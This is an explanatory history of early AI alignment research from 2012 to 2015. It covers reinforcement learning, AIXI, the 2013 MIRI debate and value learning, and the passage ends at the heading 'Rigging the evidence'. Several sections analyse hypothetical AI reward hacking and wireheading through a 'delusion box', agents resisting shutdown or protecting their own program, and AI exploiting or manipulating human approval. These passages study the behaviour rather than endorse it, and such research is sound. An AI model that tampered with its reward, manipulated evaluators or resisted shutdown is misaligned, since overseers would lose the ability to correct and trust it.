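# Early attempts to frame alignment for machine learning systems, 2012 to 2015

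## Background: learned systems and the theory that came before them

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what people intend. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Paul Christiano, who proposed ways to oversee learned systems in the same years, called the problem "AI control", a phrase that has since acquired another meaning. Others called it "value alignment".

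Until about 2012, most alignment theory concerned idealized agents, meaning decision-makers with a given goal and as much computing power as they need. Then neural networks, which learn their behaviour through training rather than following rules someone wrote, began to work very well. The early proposals for aligning learned systems draw on ideas about both idealized agents and trained networks, so this section explains both.

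### Learning from examples

A robot vacuum cleaner with a camera might need to tell dirty floor tiles from clean ones. Writing a rule for this based on pixel values is impractical. In supervised learning, the engineer instead collects examples, say 1,000 photographs of tiles, each labeled "dirty" or "clean". The model is a function that takes a photograph and returns a guess. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and a neural network may have millions of them. Training starts with random parameters, then repeatedly measures how far the guesses are from the labels and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

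A good score on those 1,000 photographs proves little, because a model with enough parameters can memorize them. So the engineer keeps another 200 out of training. If the model gets 10 of these wrong, its test error is 5%. This figure estimates the model's error rate on new photographs from the training distribution, which is whatever process produced the examples (here, photographing kitchen tiles in daylight).

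Statistical learning theory can sometimes turn such an estimate into a guarantee of the form "with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most $\varepsilon$", but the 5% estimate gives no guarantee for carpet or for tiles at night. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) pointed out in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* that these guarantees mostly cover unrealistically simple settings, such as independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that even there they require prohibitively large samples.

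### Learning from reward

Recognizing dirt does not clean a floor. The robot also has to choose actions, and no one can supply the correct move for every moment. Reinforcement learning replaces the labels with a score. At each time step $t$ there is a state $s_t$ (where the robot stands, which tiles are dirty, how full its container is). The robot takes an action $a_t$, such as moving, vacuuming or emptying the container, and receives a reward $r_t$, which is just a number. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the discounted return. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the rewards like this:

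$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\,T-t}\, r_T$$

The last step is $T$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for each tile's worth of dirt it sucks up, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and three dirty tiles in the room. A robot that cleans one tile per step and then stops has a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. A second robot vacuums one tile, empties its container back onto the floor, and repeats this forever, for a return of $1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + \dots$, or about 5.26. The second robot's return is nearly twice as high, although the floor never gets clean. The dirt-dumping robot comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark concluded that the requirement should concern how clean the floor is, and added that writing a correct specification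 can be harder than writing correct code.

How does training find a high-scoring policy? One method, Q-learning, estimates a quantity $Q^*(s,a)$ for every state and action: the best return the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. These values obey the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

which equates the value of a move with its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move from the next state $s'$. A program can start with bad estimates and keep pulling each one towards the right-hand side. The policy then falls out for free: take the action with the highest estimate.

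When a neural network produces the estimates, each update looks like a step of supervised learning, with the right-hand side as the label. But the label depends on the network's own earlier parameters, so it shifts during training. The data shift too. Mnih and colleagues noted that an agent whose current best move is to go left will collect most of its experience from the left. They reduced this problem by storing past experience and training on random samples of it. Even so, a reinforcement learner changes its own training distribution as it learns, unlike a tile classifier.

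### Agents without a training process

None of this machinery of examples and parameters appears in the older theory. Its best-known agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In the form that Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives it, AIXI picks its action at step $k$ by

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

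The formula is easier to read from the right. $q$ is a computer program that might be generating everything the agent sees. It must reproduce the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ exactly when run on a universal machine $U$ with the agent's actions as input. Each such program gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight. The square bracket adds up all reward from now until the end of the agent's life at step $m$. The alternating maxima and sums plan ahead to that step by repeatedly choosing the best action and averaging over the observations and rewards that might follow. The agent learns by eliminating programs as soon as they contradict what has happened.

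Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in all environments and better in some. This result is weaker than it sounds, as Hibbard (2014) showed with an example in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. You would not want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, he remarked, even though Google's car would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving. AIXI also cannot run on any computer, which Hutter called the model's major drawback in his original paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. A reduced version, with a time limit $t$ and a program length limit $l$, still needs computation of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. By 2012 he described AIXI as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

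AIXI's definition does not specify what the reward should be for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, at the institute that later became MIRI, had worked on that question in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In the paper's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent system should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, wherever people's extrapolated wishes agree. He defined this volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished to be and had grown up farther together. He expected the extrapolation to be unpredictable in places and self-contradictory in others. If the confusion grew too large, the system should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

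This describes the goal in fair detail but doesn't specify a procedure. The input might include a complete readout of a person's brain state, and Yudkowsky described the step that turns this input into a volition as "something complicated".

### What an engineer can take from the theory

Soares and Fallenstein defended idealized theory with an example from the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and works backwards from the ends. The full tree is too large to build, but practical chess programs approximate this ideal player, and without it there would be little reason to trust any particular shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence.

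Researchers can also use this kind of theory to identify possible problems before anyone builds a system. One such warning was that an agent very good at maximizing a reward computed from its observations will probably find ways to seize control of those observations. Hutter doubted that AIXI would hack its own reward system. He wrote "Likely no", since an agent that drugged itself would soon die and lose its long-term reward, but he referred readers to a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau on the question. AIXI's definition fits on one line, but settling how the agent would behave still required proofs.

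An engineer cannot learn anything about a particular network from AIXI. AIXI has no parameters to fit and no training distribution that its inputs could fall outside. If the tile classifier fails on carpet, knowing that an ideal agent would have kept every computable world with carpets under consideration does not help. AIXI's objective is also, by definition, the sum in the square bracket, so it cannot have learned a different one. Soares and Fallenstein conceded part of this. They wrote that confidence in a system requires an account of the problem it should solve and an account of why this practical system will solve it, and that the second would have to wait until practical smarter-than-human systems existed.

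### Why the picture changed

Deep neural networks, which stack many layers of simple units, were out of favour in computer vision in 2010. The ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that began that year, required programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), no one entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011. In 2012 the only deep entry, AlexNet, won. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 16.4% of photographs, an error rate about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. The organizers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), describes 2012 as a turning point and reports that the vast majority of entries a year later used deep convolutional networks. Engineers had not chosen AlexNet's 60 million parameters individually.

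Hutter remarked at the end of his 2012 survey that it would be "sensational" if one algorithm could learn all of the hundreds of arcade games from the 1980s by trial and error. A computable approximation of AIXI had already learned a version of Pacman, and he thought a variant of it could learn the rest. In December 2013, Mnih and colleagues at the London company DeepMind made substantial progress towards this goal by combining a deep network with Q-learning. The network took the last four screens of an Atari game, shrunk and converted to greyscale, and estimated the value of each joystick action. They used the same architecture and settings for all seven games they tried, and it beat an expert human player on three.

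*Nature* published fuller results, on 49 games, in February 2015. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reproduces a figure that compares the network with earlier methods on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. The trained network was a general learner of the sort Hutter had hoped for, at least for arcade games, but his equation was little help in predicting what it would do.

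### Three questions that learning raises

When a system learns its behaviour through training, someone has to specify its objective. In an Atari game, the score on the screen can serve as the objective, but Mnih and colleagues changed even that. Because scores varied so much between games, they set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, and they acknowledged that the agent could then no longer tell a large reward from a small one. Most tasks outside games have no score. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gave the example of a utility function that covers an entire body of law. They said that writing one was far beyond anyone's ability and that it would work badly anyway, because laws are written to be applied flexibly, case by case.

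Soares and Fallenstein suggested having the system learn its objective as well. Nobody can program a rule that finds cats in pictures, but a system can learn to find them from examples, and perhaps it could learn human values in a similar way. Other proposals were to infer a reward function from what people do (inverse reinforcement learning), or to have the agent take whichever action its overseer would rate highest (approval-directed agents).

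Soares and Fallenstein argued that passing tests in the laboratory was not enough to show that a system would behave well in new conditions. They cited a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, in which an evolutionary search for an oscillator circuit had turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed that solution. They had a similar worry about values. If the training data label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits the data may also label human-shaped dolls that mimic happiness as good.

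Even a benchmark score needs an argument before it supports a wider claim. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses ImageNet to examine when a better score shows that models have improved at image classification in general. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote in 2015 that little work had been done on how learned versions of human concepts would hold up in radically new contexts.

What the trained model pursues is the hardest of the three to pin down. Suppose the engineer repairs the reward so that it measures how clean the floor is, and the robot keeps the kitchen spotless. If all the dirt in that kitchen was dark and the tiles were pale, training would not favor a policy that seeks out dirt over one that seeks out dark patches, because both earn the same reward. On a floor with black tiles, the dark-patch robot would still scrub competently, but it would scrub clean tiles all day because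 it had never been aiming at dirt.

In 2004, Yudkowsky described a more extreme case, in which an AI trained to make humans smile might acquire a utility function that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Soares and Fallenstein used an analogy with evolution. People can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and feel no urge to give up contraception. Likewise, a system clever enough to work out its makers' goals need not adopt them. Neither the thought experiment nor the analogy was evidence about neural networks, and neither came with an explanation of how training produces one aim instead of another.

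Much of the early writing on these questions came out as technical reports and blog posts. In a 2011 report, Peter de Blanc examined what happens to an agent's goals when its model of the world changes. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that agents with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as avoiding interruption. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is a reference point for both agendas discussed above. In August 2014 Christiano sketched on his blog a way to extrapolate a person's considered judgement, and the same year Nate Soares wrote *The Value Learning Problem*. The table lists these alongside the results in machine learning.

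| Date | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Ring and Orseau | Whether a reward maximizer would tamper with its own reward |
| May 2011 | De Blanc | An agent's goals when its model of the world changes |
| February 2012 | Hutter | Survey of AIXI and its approximations |
| 2012 | Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* | Subgoals that agents with different goals would share |
| 2012 | AlexNet | A deep network wins the ImageNet challenge |
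| December 2013 | Mnih and colleagues | One learning method for seven Atari games, from pixels |
| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Risks from superintelligent systems and ways to specify their goals |
| August 2014 | Christiano's blog post | Extrapolating a person's considered judgement |
| November 2014 | Hibbard | Idealized agents and how to avoid unintended behaviour |
| 2014 | Soares, *The Value Learning Problem* | Systems that learn what to value |
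| 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein | MIRI's research agenda |
| January 2015 | Russell, Dewey and Tegmark | Research priorities for robust and beneficial AI |
| February 2015 | Atari results in *Nature* | The deep network extended to 49 games |

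## The 2013 dispute over whether learned systems could be made safe

On 27 October 2013, five people met to argue about whether MIRI was working on the right problems. Two were from MIRI, research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky and executive director Luke Muehlhauser. Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting because he and two Stanford scientists kept agreeing that MIRI's strategy was bad. The scientists were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoc in biophysics who now runs the AI company Anthropic.

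MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements and a 62-page transcript, which its staff had edited and paraphrased. Steinhardt drafted the summary. Yudkowsky felt that the draft expressed his views poorly and sent replacements. Steinhardt included most of them unchanged and did not revise his own statements, so the summary is a good guide to what each side believed.

### Safety from the start, or safety later

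Yudkowsky called a powerful AI that reliably does what is good for people "Friendly AI". He doubted that anyone could build a powerful system out of whatever parts worked and make it friendly afterwards. He expected advanced AI to rewrite its own code, and an error in the part that chooses actions or approves rewrites could permanently change the system's aims. Designers who start with a safe architecture know which parts they can build loosely, such as a theorem prover whose proofs another component checks. He didn't think they could start with the loose parts and add a safe architecture later. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, whose engineers choose a different architecture than they would if they only wanted to solve the problem cheaply.

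Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later in development they could add it. Building it in from the start would take the least technical work but a lot more outreach.

Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a learned vision system in a Friendly AI if, within 10 or 20 years, Google used statistical learning to build one about as good as the human visual cortex. Yudkowsky mostly would. He was happy with a well-understood learning algorithm that only formed beliefs about what it saw. He was even "basically fine" with learned policies, provided they did not control self-modification and computers stayed about as powerful as they were. The disagreement was therefore narrower than it first sounded. Yudkowsky wanted rigour in the parts that pick actions and rewrite the system, and Amodei wanted to know why anyone should worry about goals at a lower level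 than that.

Both of them pictured an AI as a set of modules. The Atari network that Mnih and colleagues published two months later was not divided that way. An engineer can't build the perception loosely and the choice of action rigorously if the same parameters handle both. Amodei's suggestion that people could test the pieces separately has the same problem.

### Proof and statistics

Everyone agreed that a general AI would be far more complicated than a Mars rover, Muehlhauser's example of careful engineering. Amodei asked whether the right response was to try harder for formal proofs or to think more statistically. Steinhardt favoured statistics. He said the rover's designers could rely on a very restricted environment because in space "there's not that much stuff".

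Yudkowsky trusted statistical guarantees, but only for what they cover. Suppose someone draws from a barrel 1,000 times without a failure. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, puts the chance that the next draw fails at

$$\frac{0+1}{1000+2} \approx 0.1\%$$

Using test results to judge whether a learned system is safe assumes that its later behaviour will come from the same distribution as its behaviour in testing. Yudkowsky objected that this would not hold for a superintelligent system, because it would have options that it never had during testing. He called this a "context change".

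Self-modification increases the risk because each rewrite could corrupt the system's aims. If each has an independent chance $p$ of doing so, the chance of getting through $n$ rewrites safely is $(1-p)^n$, which is only about 37% when $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a proof that the risk does not recur with every rewrite. The theorems would be about the system's reasoning, much as chip designers prove things about their circuits. They would not be about the outside world, which he thought logic describes badly.

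Steinhardt thought logical approaches were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. But he didn't name a statistical method that would cover a system whose abilities change, and Yudkowsky had no proof for any system that learns.

### The AI that makes people smile

Yudkowsky reused his 2004 smiley-face example to explain why testing would miss the problem. At first the AI is too weak to get smiles except by making people happy. Its programmers run it 10,000 times, see happy people every time, and conclude that it makes people happy. Later it becomes powerful enough to manufacture smiley faces directly and does that instead. Its goal has not changed, but all of the tests took place before it could manufacture the faces.

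Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". He and Amodei argued that to make people smile, the AI would need a detailed model of what makes them smile. If its model were so brittle that it confused happiness with a smiley face, it would fail at ordinary tasks long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference perfectly well and that the programmers had misunderstood. He was right about this example, because a system can know that a smiley face is not a happy person and still produce the face.

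Amodei then made a better argument. He suggested that many of the AIs capable of ending the world would first be stopped by some mistake about how the world works, perhaps because they had trained inside a game. Safety would then tend to come with competence. Yudkowsky answered that competence is necessary for safety but does not guarantee it.

Steinhardt also pointed out that the world changes all the time. Google might change its web address, and a system that can't cope with such changes will never reach human-level intelligence. He asked why the change to superintelligence should be fundamentally different. Yudkowsky admitted that the problems were fundamentally similar, and said that this was why there was any hope at all. But the smile-maker could cope very well with a new web address, since coping helps it get more smiles. Steinhardt's argument works only if a bad goal makes the system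 perform worse during development. In the example it doesn't, because smiles and happiness coincide in every test.

Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap. Amodei found it weird that anyone would give a sophisticated AI such a crude goal, and Yudkowsky replied that the programmers hadn't known what its goal was. If so, something in development must have given the system the goal "smiles" instead of "happiness" and kept that goal fixed while the rest of the system grew more sophisticated. Yudkowsky still did not describe a training process that would do this. The wrong goal is possible, as it is for the cleaning robot that scrubs dark patches, but its being possible doesn't show that it is likely.

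### Why reality corrects beliefs but not values

Steinhardt asked why values should be more fragile than beliefs if an AI can learn both. Yudkowsky said that "reality bites back" against false beliefs. An AI that believes things fall upward will make bad predictions, which the parts of the system that still work can detect. But if someone changes 10% of its utility function, the other 90% provides no way to detect the error.

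Bayes' rule makes the difference explicit. An agent that holds a hypothesis $h$ and sees evidence $e$ updates like this:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

If $h$ implies that dropped cups rise, then $P(e \mid h)$ is tiny every time a cup hits the floor, and $h$ soon becomes improbable. The rule doesn't include the utility function. Two agents with identical beliefs expect the same observations, even if one wants people to be happy and the other wants as many paperclips as possible, so no observation can favour one utility function over the other. The paperclip maximizer can therefore learn everything about people without changing its goal.

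Designers might get around this with what the two men called a meta-utility function, which specifies how the AI should work out its utility function from evidence. This turns questions about values into questions about people, which evidence can answer. Steinhardt mentioned programs that watch an expert drive and infer how much the driver minds bumpy or slippery roads. Yudkowsky asked whether the programmers had classified the roads beforehand, and Steinhardt said they had. Yudkowsky also wanted a meta-utility function, but he expected it to be only 10% of the work. The rest would be building an AI in which the function kept working as the AI improved itself.

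The asymmetry also applies to the meta-utility function. If that function treats whatever people click on as what they want, more data will make the AI better at predicting clicks, but none of the data will show that clicks are the wrong measure.

Steinhardt preferred to call the learning of abstract concepts "weakly supervised", because data about the world correct concrete guesses directly but correct abstract concepts indirectly, through many layers. Such data don't supervise values at all, he said, unless designers can tie values to something that does provide feedback. This view accepts Yudkowsky's asymmetry but gives machine learning researchers the task of finding observable things that carry information about what people value.

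By June 2015, Steinhardt had gone further, calling the asymmetry between knowledge and values "fundamental" and more than a fact about existing technology. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), where he made this claim, he listed the asymmetry among the reasons why highly capable AI might be hard to control.

### What an AI learns about approval

An AI that learns values from people needs a concept of what people value, but it may not form the right one. Yudkowsky distinguished categories that help with prediction, which he called natural, from categories that matter only to someone who already cares. His example was whether Terri Schiavo was a person. She was an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over her feeding tube until her death in 2005. An AI could know every fact about her brain, and deciding whether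 she was a person would not improve its predictions. Steinhardt, Amodei and Karnofsky disagreed with him and thought the category was natural.

Steinhardt argued that an AI has to predict what people will do, so it would end up with categories for all the things they care about, though it might not connect those categories to its actions. Yudkowsky replied that the natural category is whatever makes people say "Yay", which includes "all the ways you fool humans". For example, people's answers change with the wording of a question, and a model of approval that left this out would make bad predictions. Correcting those errors pushes the concept towards what people can be talked into, which is a serious problem for any plan to train a system on human judgement.

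Steinhardt thought that a good model would distinguish the reasons people agree to things, such as careful thought, an emotional appeal, or the AI having "zapped" their cerebral cortex. The person's actual desires would be one of perhaps a thousand such categories, although the AI might not treat that one as special. Yudkowsky doubted that the model would include this category at all. To manipulate people, a paperclip maximizer would need to know that losses hurt them more than equal gains please them, but it would have no reason to work out what they would want without that bias.

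Both men could be partly right. A capable model might contain a concept of what people really want, while training on approval ties its actions to the broader concept because that fits the training signal better. Later experiments did find trained models exploiting their evaluators' mistakes. Steinhardt's category helps only if someone can distinguish it from the other 999.

### Keeping people in charge

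Karnofsky thought the participants in the discussion assumed too readily that someone would write down a utility function and press "go". He had earlier described a "Google Maps AGI", which would show a plan and its expected results and leave the user to decide whether to follow it.

Yudkowsky worried about plans that nobody fully understands. Suppose someone asks an AI system to design a facility that makes proteins to cure malaria, and the design includes a second, small AI labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei said people could ask the system to predict what would happen with and without that component, and someone would notice when the predictions eventually diverged. Yudkowsky agreed that this might work, unless somebody had tried to make the system safer by preventing it from predicting more than a year ahead.

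Amodei also suggested that an AI store as little internal state as possible between requests, which might leave less room for manipulation. Yudkowsky didn't think that would help. He argued that if an AI designs an aircraft's wing, loses its memory and then designs the rest, whatever led it to manipulate people the first time will lead it to do so again.

They came closest to agreement on what would settle the matter. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this "the linchpin point". Steinhardt was fairly hopeful about transparency, because engineers have to understand a program to some degree in order to debug it. Yudkowsky thought engineers look first for algorithms that work, and if the internals are hard to interpret, they give up on interpreting them and use the algorithm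 anyway.

### Was it too early?

Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was so hard that people should wait for better tools, and that the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI". This approach works only if the tools arrive with time to spare and the AI in the laboratory resembles the dangerous one. Yudkowsky doubted that there would be time to spare, because by then development might be fast and hard to control.

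Yudkowsky asked researchers to describe an agent that has no incentive to prevent its own shutdown. An agent that wants to stack red blocks as high as possible will build a lower stack if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to resist. Steinhardt suggested a program that checks an input every thousand instructions and halts if the input is 1. Yudkowsky objected that the AI would build itself a new machine without that feature. Steinhardt then suggested an agent that maximizes its utility but must always halt when a light comes on. Yudkowsky said such an agent would put its hand between the person and the button so that the light never came on, and Steinhardt agreed.

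He also agreed that the problem was important, but he thought researchers first needed a sensible way to describe an AI that reasons about itself as part of its environment. This objection is more useful than a general warning that it was too early, because he identified the missing step.

Andrew Ng, who had led the Google Brain deep learning project and was then chief scientist at Baidu, told Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that fears of "evil killer robots" were overblown. He said that software was becoming more intelligent, but that this did not mean it was about to become sentient. He was more concerned about jobs, such as those of 3.5 million American truck drivers. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023) quotes him as saying, also in 2015, that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason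 that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He was still using the comparison in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

Sentience is mostly irrelevant, since the smile-maker doesn't need to feel anything. The comparison with Mars is harder to dismiss. Nobody has been there, so a housing policy for Martian cities would probably be useless by the time anyone needed it. Safety research in 2015 might be equally useless if nobody knew how advanced AI would work. Readers of Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex put the objection more sharply, arguing that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have recommended keeping the punch cards in a locked box.

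In his reply, *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work* (2015), Alexander argued that some problems affect whole classes of minds. One example was reinforcement learners seizing their own reward signal. He said he would be extraordinarily surprised if future AI used neither reinforcement learning nor formal decision-making.

He also disagreed with people who wanted to wait and test. He argued that a design that works well in a stupid system can fail in a clever one, and that tests on the stupid system will not reveal this. Animals, for example, never evolved a defence against heroin, because until recently no animal was clever enough to make it. Even so, he put the probability that useful research was possible in 2015 at only about 50%, and gave the same probability to the claim that people should start.

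Steinhardt's reply relied less on predictions. In his essay, he called the objection "quite reasonable in the abstract", but argued that researchers already understood some of the risks, that some would arrive in the medium term, and that work on them would often make existing systems more usable as well. He wrote that people should put at least as much thought into building an AI as into building a bridge. He had made a similar pitch in a January 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser, summarized in MIRI (2014), pointing first to the harm that badly engineered systems do and then to how much people will come to rely on autonomous ones.

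If that is right, the research is useful even if superintelligence never arrives. But the argument applies only to work that present systems need, so it gives little support to MIRI's theory of self-modifying agents. It supports value learning more strongly, for which Steinhardt cited a 2000 paper by Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour.

The objection persisted after these replies. Conn (2016) said in *Transcript* that researchers at that summer's White House symposia on AI often insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

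### How the forecasts turned out

Yudkowsky said in passing that neural networks had "lost". Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around", which was obviously right. The two then agreed that people now liked methods with transparent internals. That was wrong, and less than two years later Steinhardt's own essay described machine learning models as opaque. Yudkowsky's remark about engineers who use what they can't interpret has held up much better. Amodei and Steinhardt had expected examining the internal state of a question-answering AI not to be too hard, but for large neural networks it has been very hard.

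They did better on whether a question-answering system without goals was plausible. Yudkowsky thought such a system might take 50 years longer to develop than Friendly AI. Chatbots that answer questions in fluent English arrived within about ten years, before anyone had solved Friendly AI. He could reply that he meant a system with no goals at any level, and nobody has shown that a large model fits that description.

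Steinhardt forecast that AI below human level would not have a huge impact on the development of later AI, which looks like a poor forecast now that companies use their models to write code for the next ones. Yudkowsky expected that in 30 years nobody would yet be working on the meta-utility function. Companies already train models on human ratings, which is at least a crude way of learning an objective from people, so he was right only if the term means something much more demanding. The change of context he feared most, the move to superintelligence, has not happened, so nobody can yet say who was right about it.

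Amodei and Steinhardt returned to the subject in June 2016 in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written with Olah and other colleagues (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper treated the wrong objective function as one source of accidents in machine learning systems. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which introduced the paper, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei and Steinhardt had found the smile-maker's kind of failure implausible in 2013, but the 2016 paper presented wrong objectives as a practical research problem that could arise from poor design and did not require a superintelligence.

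## Reward signals and utility functions learned from evidence

People who write a reward by hand can easily leave out something they care about, which is why the cleaning robot earned more reward by dumping dirt than by cleaning. Even if the formula is perfect, the agent receives its output as a number, and a capable agent might change that number without doing the task. Several researchers therefore concluded that an agent should learn its goal from evidence instead of receiving it as a reward.

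### Seizing the reward signal

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analysed agents modelled on AIXI that can interfere with their own senses. Between the agent and the world they placed a "delusion box", a function $d_t$ that turns the true observation $o^e_t$ into the one the agent receives:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box leaves the agent's observations unchanged, but the agent writes the code for $d_t$ as part of each action. A reinforcement learner's observation includes its reward, a number between 0 and 1, so it can write a $d_t$ that always outputs a reward of 1.

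Whether it does so depends on two quantities. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Honest work is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes a perfect reward in worlds without a box. The agent will therefore use the box no later than when

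$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns an agent 0.5 on average, it will switch once it is about 67% sure. Even an agent that does its job very well and earns 0.9 will switch once it is about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had explored enough to become as sure as it needed to be.

Hutter had doubted that AIXI would overwrite its own reward, because an agent that drugged itself would soon die. But Ring and Orseau's agent overwrites only its reward and still sees everything else, so it can look after itself. They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, they argued, the best reward maximizer behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own program, since that program keeps the reward at 1. This is more worrying than an agent that drugs itself and does nothing else, because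 an agent that protects its program has a reason to resist anyone who might switch it off.

Replacing the reward with a goal did not help as long as observations defined the goal. The goal-seeking agent would use the box to show itself observations that counted as success, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions would use it to make its observations easy to predict. Only the agent that sought knowledge did not use the box constantly, but a machine built for a task such as vacuuming needs an aim besides learning surprising things.

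Ring and Orseau presented most of their claims as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. The bigger limitation is that their reinforcement learner maximizes future reward by definition. A network trained with rewards might pursue something else, and their argument can't show whether it would.

### An agent that is unsure what to value

Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. He proposed a "value learner", which starts out unsure of its utility function. It spreads its belief over many candidates and updates on evidence. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses its action at step $k$ by

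$$a_k = \arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{h} P_1(h \mid h_{<k}, a)\ \sum_{U} P_2(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $a$ is an action the agent could take now, and $h_{<k}$ is everything it has done and observed so far. Each $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations that might result, and $P_1$ is the agent's estimate of how likely that history is if it takes $a$. Each candidate utility function $U$ gives the history a score $U(h)$, and $P_2(U \mid h)$ is the probability the agent would assign to $U$ after that history. The inner sum averages the scores over the candidate utility functions, and the outer sum averages the results over the possible histories.

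Suppose the robot finds papers on the floor. It can throw them away (action A) or clean around them (action B). Under hypothesis $U_1$ they are rubbish, and A is worth 1. Under $U_2$ they are somebody's only notes, and A is worth −5. B is worth 0.5 either way.

| Confidence in $U_1$ | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-5) = -0.8$ | 0.5 | B |
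| 95% | $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-5) = 0.7$ | 0.5 | A |

The value learner throws the papers away only if the probability is above about 92%. At 70%, it leaves them alone because a mistake would do so much harm, while a robot that acted on its best guess would throw them away.

The robot also has a reason to ask. If the owner always answers truthfully, a robot at 70% confidence expects $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$ after asking, compared with 0.5 if it cleans around the papers, so an answer is worth up to 0.35 to it.

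All of this depends on $P_2$. The agent learns which utility function to use, but its designers have to supply the candidate functions, their initial probabilities, and the rule for treating observations as evidence about values. $P_2$ is the meta-utility function from the 2013 dispute, written as a probability, and if it is wrong, more data still won't correct it.

The evidence can come from people's behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or from human ratings. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the hand-written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, which the agent should interpret in light of the situations the designer had in mind. If the designer never considered a certain type of terrain, the reward carries little information about it, and a cautious robot can avoid that terrain. The paper's experiments suggested that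 this approach reduces the side effects of a badly written reward. The method still assumes that the reward produces good behaviour in the situations the designer did consider.

### Rigging the evidence

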